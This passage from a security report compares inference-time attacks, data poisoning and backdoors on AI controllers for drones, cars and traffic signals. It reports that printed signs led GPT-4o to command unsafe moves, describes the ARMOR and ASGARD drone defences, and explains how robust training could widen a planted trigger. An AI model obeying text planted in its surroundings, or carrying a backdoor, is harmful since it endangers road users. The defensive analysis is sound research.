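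Wording mattered more than colour. In the landing task, a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours misled GPT-4o in 6.3 per cent of cases. Better phrases in plain colours succeeded in 25.5 per cent, and optimising both wording and colour raised this to 72.8 per cent. In one driving test, GPT-4o's output noted that moving forward could cause a collision but still told the vehicle to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

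In a flight simulator, a drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but chose the hazardous roof in 92 per cent of runs with a sign. Burbano and colleagues also tested printed signs on a small robot car with an obstacle ahead. GPT-4o commanded the car to proceed in 87.8 per cent of cases with a sign on the obstacle, 92.5 per cent with a sign beside it and 4.3 per cent with no sign. The corresponding figures for InternVL were 54.3, 42.1 and 17.4 per cent. The robot car figures are rates of wrong commands in response to photographs, not collision rates.

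A policy built on such a model might keep this weakness after reinforcement learning. CLEAR takes its frozen vision and language parts from a smaller, newer InternVL model, so it may also respond to written instructions in a scene. However, its earlier imitation training could have changed that, and Burbano and colleagues did not test CLEAR.

### False sensor readings and motor commands on drones

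Two defences from the University of British Columbia protect drone controllers trained with PPO. Both were tested in simulation on one type of quadcopter. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which deals with falsified sensor readings.

ARMOR trains in two stages. In the simulator, a "teacher" network receives the drone's state along with details a real drone would not have, such as which sensor is under attack and how large the error is. It compresses this into a short list of numbers, and the policy learns to fly from that list. A "student" network then learns to produce nearly the same list from only the last 200 estimates of the drone's state. Only the student and the policy run on the drone.

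Across attacks on five sensors, including GPS and the gyroscope, ARMOR completed an average of 87.4 per cent of missions (88 in the text) and never crashed. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains a policy against a simulated attacker, completed 83 per cent and also never crashed.

The difference between RARL and ARMOR was much larger for unfamiliar attacks. After training only on false GPS readings, RARL completed none of its missions with false gyroscope readings, while ARMOR completed 60 per cent. After training only on false gyroscope readings, RARL completed 5 per cent of its missions with false GPS readings, and ARMOR completed 70 per cent.

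*ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) studied an attacker who overwrites commands in a drone's memory after the policy has issued them. ASGARD adds a small network between the policy and the motors. At every step, the network compares the command with the drone's recent movements and the state the policy expected to reach, then sends the motors the command it estimates the policy intended. The table gives the share of missions completed.

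| Falsified command | Ordinary policy | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch (forward or backward) | 18% | 25% | 95% |
| Roll (sideways) | 19% | 23% | 94% |
| Thrust (up or down) | 61% | 68% | 97% |
| Gain (overall speed) | 64% | 85% | 94% |
| All four | 0% | 0% | 67% |

ARMOR's poor results are unsurprising because its designers built it for false sensor readings. ASGARD works only if an attacker cannot alter its networks, which Salehi and Pattabiraman assume are in read-only memory. An attacker who could overwrite commands after ASGARD had corrected them would presumably defeat it. Salehi and Pattabiraman say only that ASGARD's position shortens the time available for tampering.

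Neither defence would repair a poisoned policy. If a backdoored policy issued a dive command, ASGARD would treat that command as intended and restore it if anyone tried to change it. ARMOR might filter out a trigger made of false sensor readings, but a trigger that was a real object or vehicle would involve no false readings to filter out.

### Why training against altered inputs can leave a backdoor

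Many defences against inference-time attacks train the policy to do well under the worst permitted change to its observations:

choose π to maximise the lowest return under any change c with ‖c‖ ≤ b,

where b is the largest change the developer wants the policy to withstand. This covers only changes within b of the situations that occur in training. Suppose a traffic signal never has more than 20 cars on the side road and the developer trains it to tolerate miscounts of up to 4. Training then covers counts up to 24, and a backdoor at 99 remains untouched.

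If the poisoned records are part of this training, the defence could strengthen the backdoor. The attacker has set the rewards to favour a main-road green at a count of 99. Training the policy to tolerate miscounts of up to 4 would teach it to give the same green at any count from 95 to 103, so the attacker would no longer need a count of exactly 99.

Adversarial training can protect against only a narrow range of attacks. RARL failed against unfamiliar sensor attacks, though Dash and colleagues did not test it against a backdoor. Adversarial training could still help if the trigger were a very small change and the developer used true rewards. A search for harmful changes might then find the trigger, and the policy would learn to ignore it.

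### Access, cost and scale

The table compares the typical forms of each attack.

| | Inference-time attack | Poisoned policy without a trigger | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Surroundings, sensors, messages or commands | Training pipeline | Training pipeline (or finished weights), then the place where the trigger must appear |
| When the attacker pays the cost | At each attack, sometimes after preparation | Before deployment | Mostly before deployment, with a small cost for each trigger |
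| Vehicles exposed | Those that receive the false input or meet the attacker | All that run the policy | All that run the policy, when they meet the trigger |
| Need to be present | Usually, in person or by radio, though a sign can be left behind | No | Usually, unless ordinary traffic supplies the trigger |
| Visibility in testing | Good if the tests include that kind of attack | Good with true rewards and an untampered simulator | Poor unless the tests include the trigger |
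| Persistence | Until the false input stops | Until the developer replaces or repairs the policy | Until the developer replaces or repairs the policy |
| Remedy | Authenticated messages, plausibility checks, more robust policies | Remove the source and retrain | Remove the source and retrain, and block the trigger if known |

A backdoor can fail if the developer retrains the policy before the attacker uses the trigger, or if the attacker never gets close enough to a vehicle to show it. Even so, training access gives the attacker an advantage, because they can choose a convenient trigger beforehand, such as the movements of nearby cars, whereas someone attacking a clean policy has to find a weakness.

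Inference-time attacks can also affect many vehicles. When the target was GPT-4o, the signs in CHAI worked about as well on new images as on those used to design them, so the same sign might work against every vehicle that uses that model in the same way. But an attacker would still have to put up the sign on every street where they wanted it to work.

At the Cologne junction, the attacker who used a copy of the controller sent false reports at 77 per cent of decisions, or about 277 an hour, for as long as the attack lasted. The controller trained for 100,000 steps, so poisoning 0.5 per cent of them, the upper limit in the SleeperNets driving test, would have required 500 false steps in total. The attacker in operation would send that many false reports in less than two hours. However, 500 false steps might not be enough to plant a backdoor in this controller, and they could be far harder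 to insert than radio messages.

None of the transport studies described here measures both kinds of attack on the same task, so their results do not show which does more harm. A fair test could use this junction, with the same traffic and controller, and compare the effect of false reports sent during training with that of the same number sent once the controller is in operation. It would also have to base the training rewards on the reported queues, as a real traffic signal might.

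### Attacks outside simulation

People have misled production vehicles and public traffic services in operation. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab used small stickers on the road to make a Tesla on Autopilot steer into the opposite lane. In 2020, researchers at McAfee put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign, and an older Tesla read it as 85 and began to accelerate. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

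False reports have also worked outside simulation. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled 99 phones through Berlin in a handcart, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam on a nearly empty street.

These cases show that such attacks are practical, but they are not evidence about reinforcement learning. The two Tesla tests misled camera systems that recognise lanes and signs, and the phones misled a map service that did not control any vehicle or signal.

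None of the studies or incidents described here includes a confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning a transport controller. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Few vehicles and signals use reinforcement learning, so there have been few targets. After a crash caused by a backdoor, an investigator who examined only the vehicle would find working sensors and an apparently normal policy. The developer might be the only party with the training records, and might not publish its findings.

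A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the absence of reports can reveal. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has poisoned a controller, and a 5 per cent chance that the public would have heard about it if they had. The absence of reports then lowers the estimate only to about 9.5 per cent. For a different kind of attack, equally likely to have happened but with an 80 per cent chance of becoming public, it would lower the estimate to about 2 per cent. The absence of reports is also a poor reason to believe that hidden attacks have taken place.

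### Which threat should come first?

Attacks on systems in operation arguably deserve attention first because they already work on vehicles people can buy, and many need no insider. In the traffic-signal studies, the simplest attackers knew nothing about the policy but did almost as much damage as better-informed ones, or more. Anyone can put up a misleading road sign, while researchers disagree about how realistic access to a training pipeline is.

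People who would secure the training pipeline first can point to scale and timing. A single poisoned policy could reach thousands of vehicles. If an attack in operation affects one car and a backdoor affects 3,000, the backdoor puts as many cars at risk on average even if it is 3,000 times less likely. Nobody has reliable figures for either probability. A backdoor also takes longer to fix, because the developer has to find its source, retrain the policy and retest it, whereas a city can take down a misleading sign within minutes. Some protections have to be in place before training begins, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a missing provenance record afterwards.

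Which kind of attack to defend against first should depend on who is deciding. A city whose signals rely on reports from vehicles should deal with false reports first, because the attack is easy and the evidence for it is direct. A company that trains one policy for a large fleet has more reason to secure its training pipeline early, especially if it buys simulators or models.

Some measures work against both training-time attacks and attacks on systems in operation. The range check that blocks a trigger of 99 cars would also block the more extreme false reports. An independent safety layer can reject a dangerous command whether a misleading sign or a poisoned policy caused it. However, a false report of 15 cars in a lane that holds 20 would pass the range check, and an attacker could also choose that number as a trigger.
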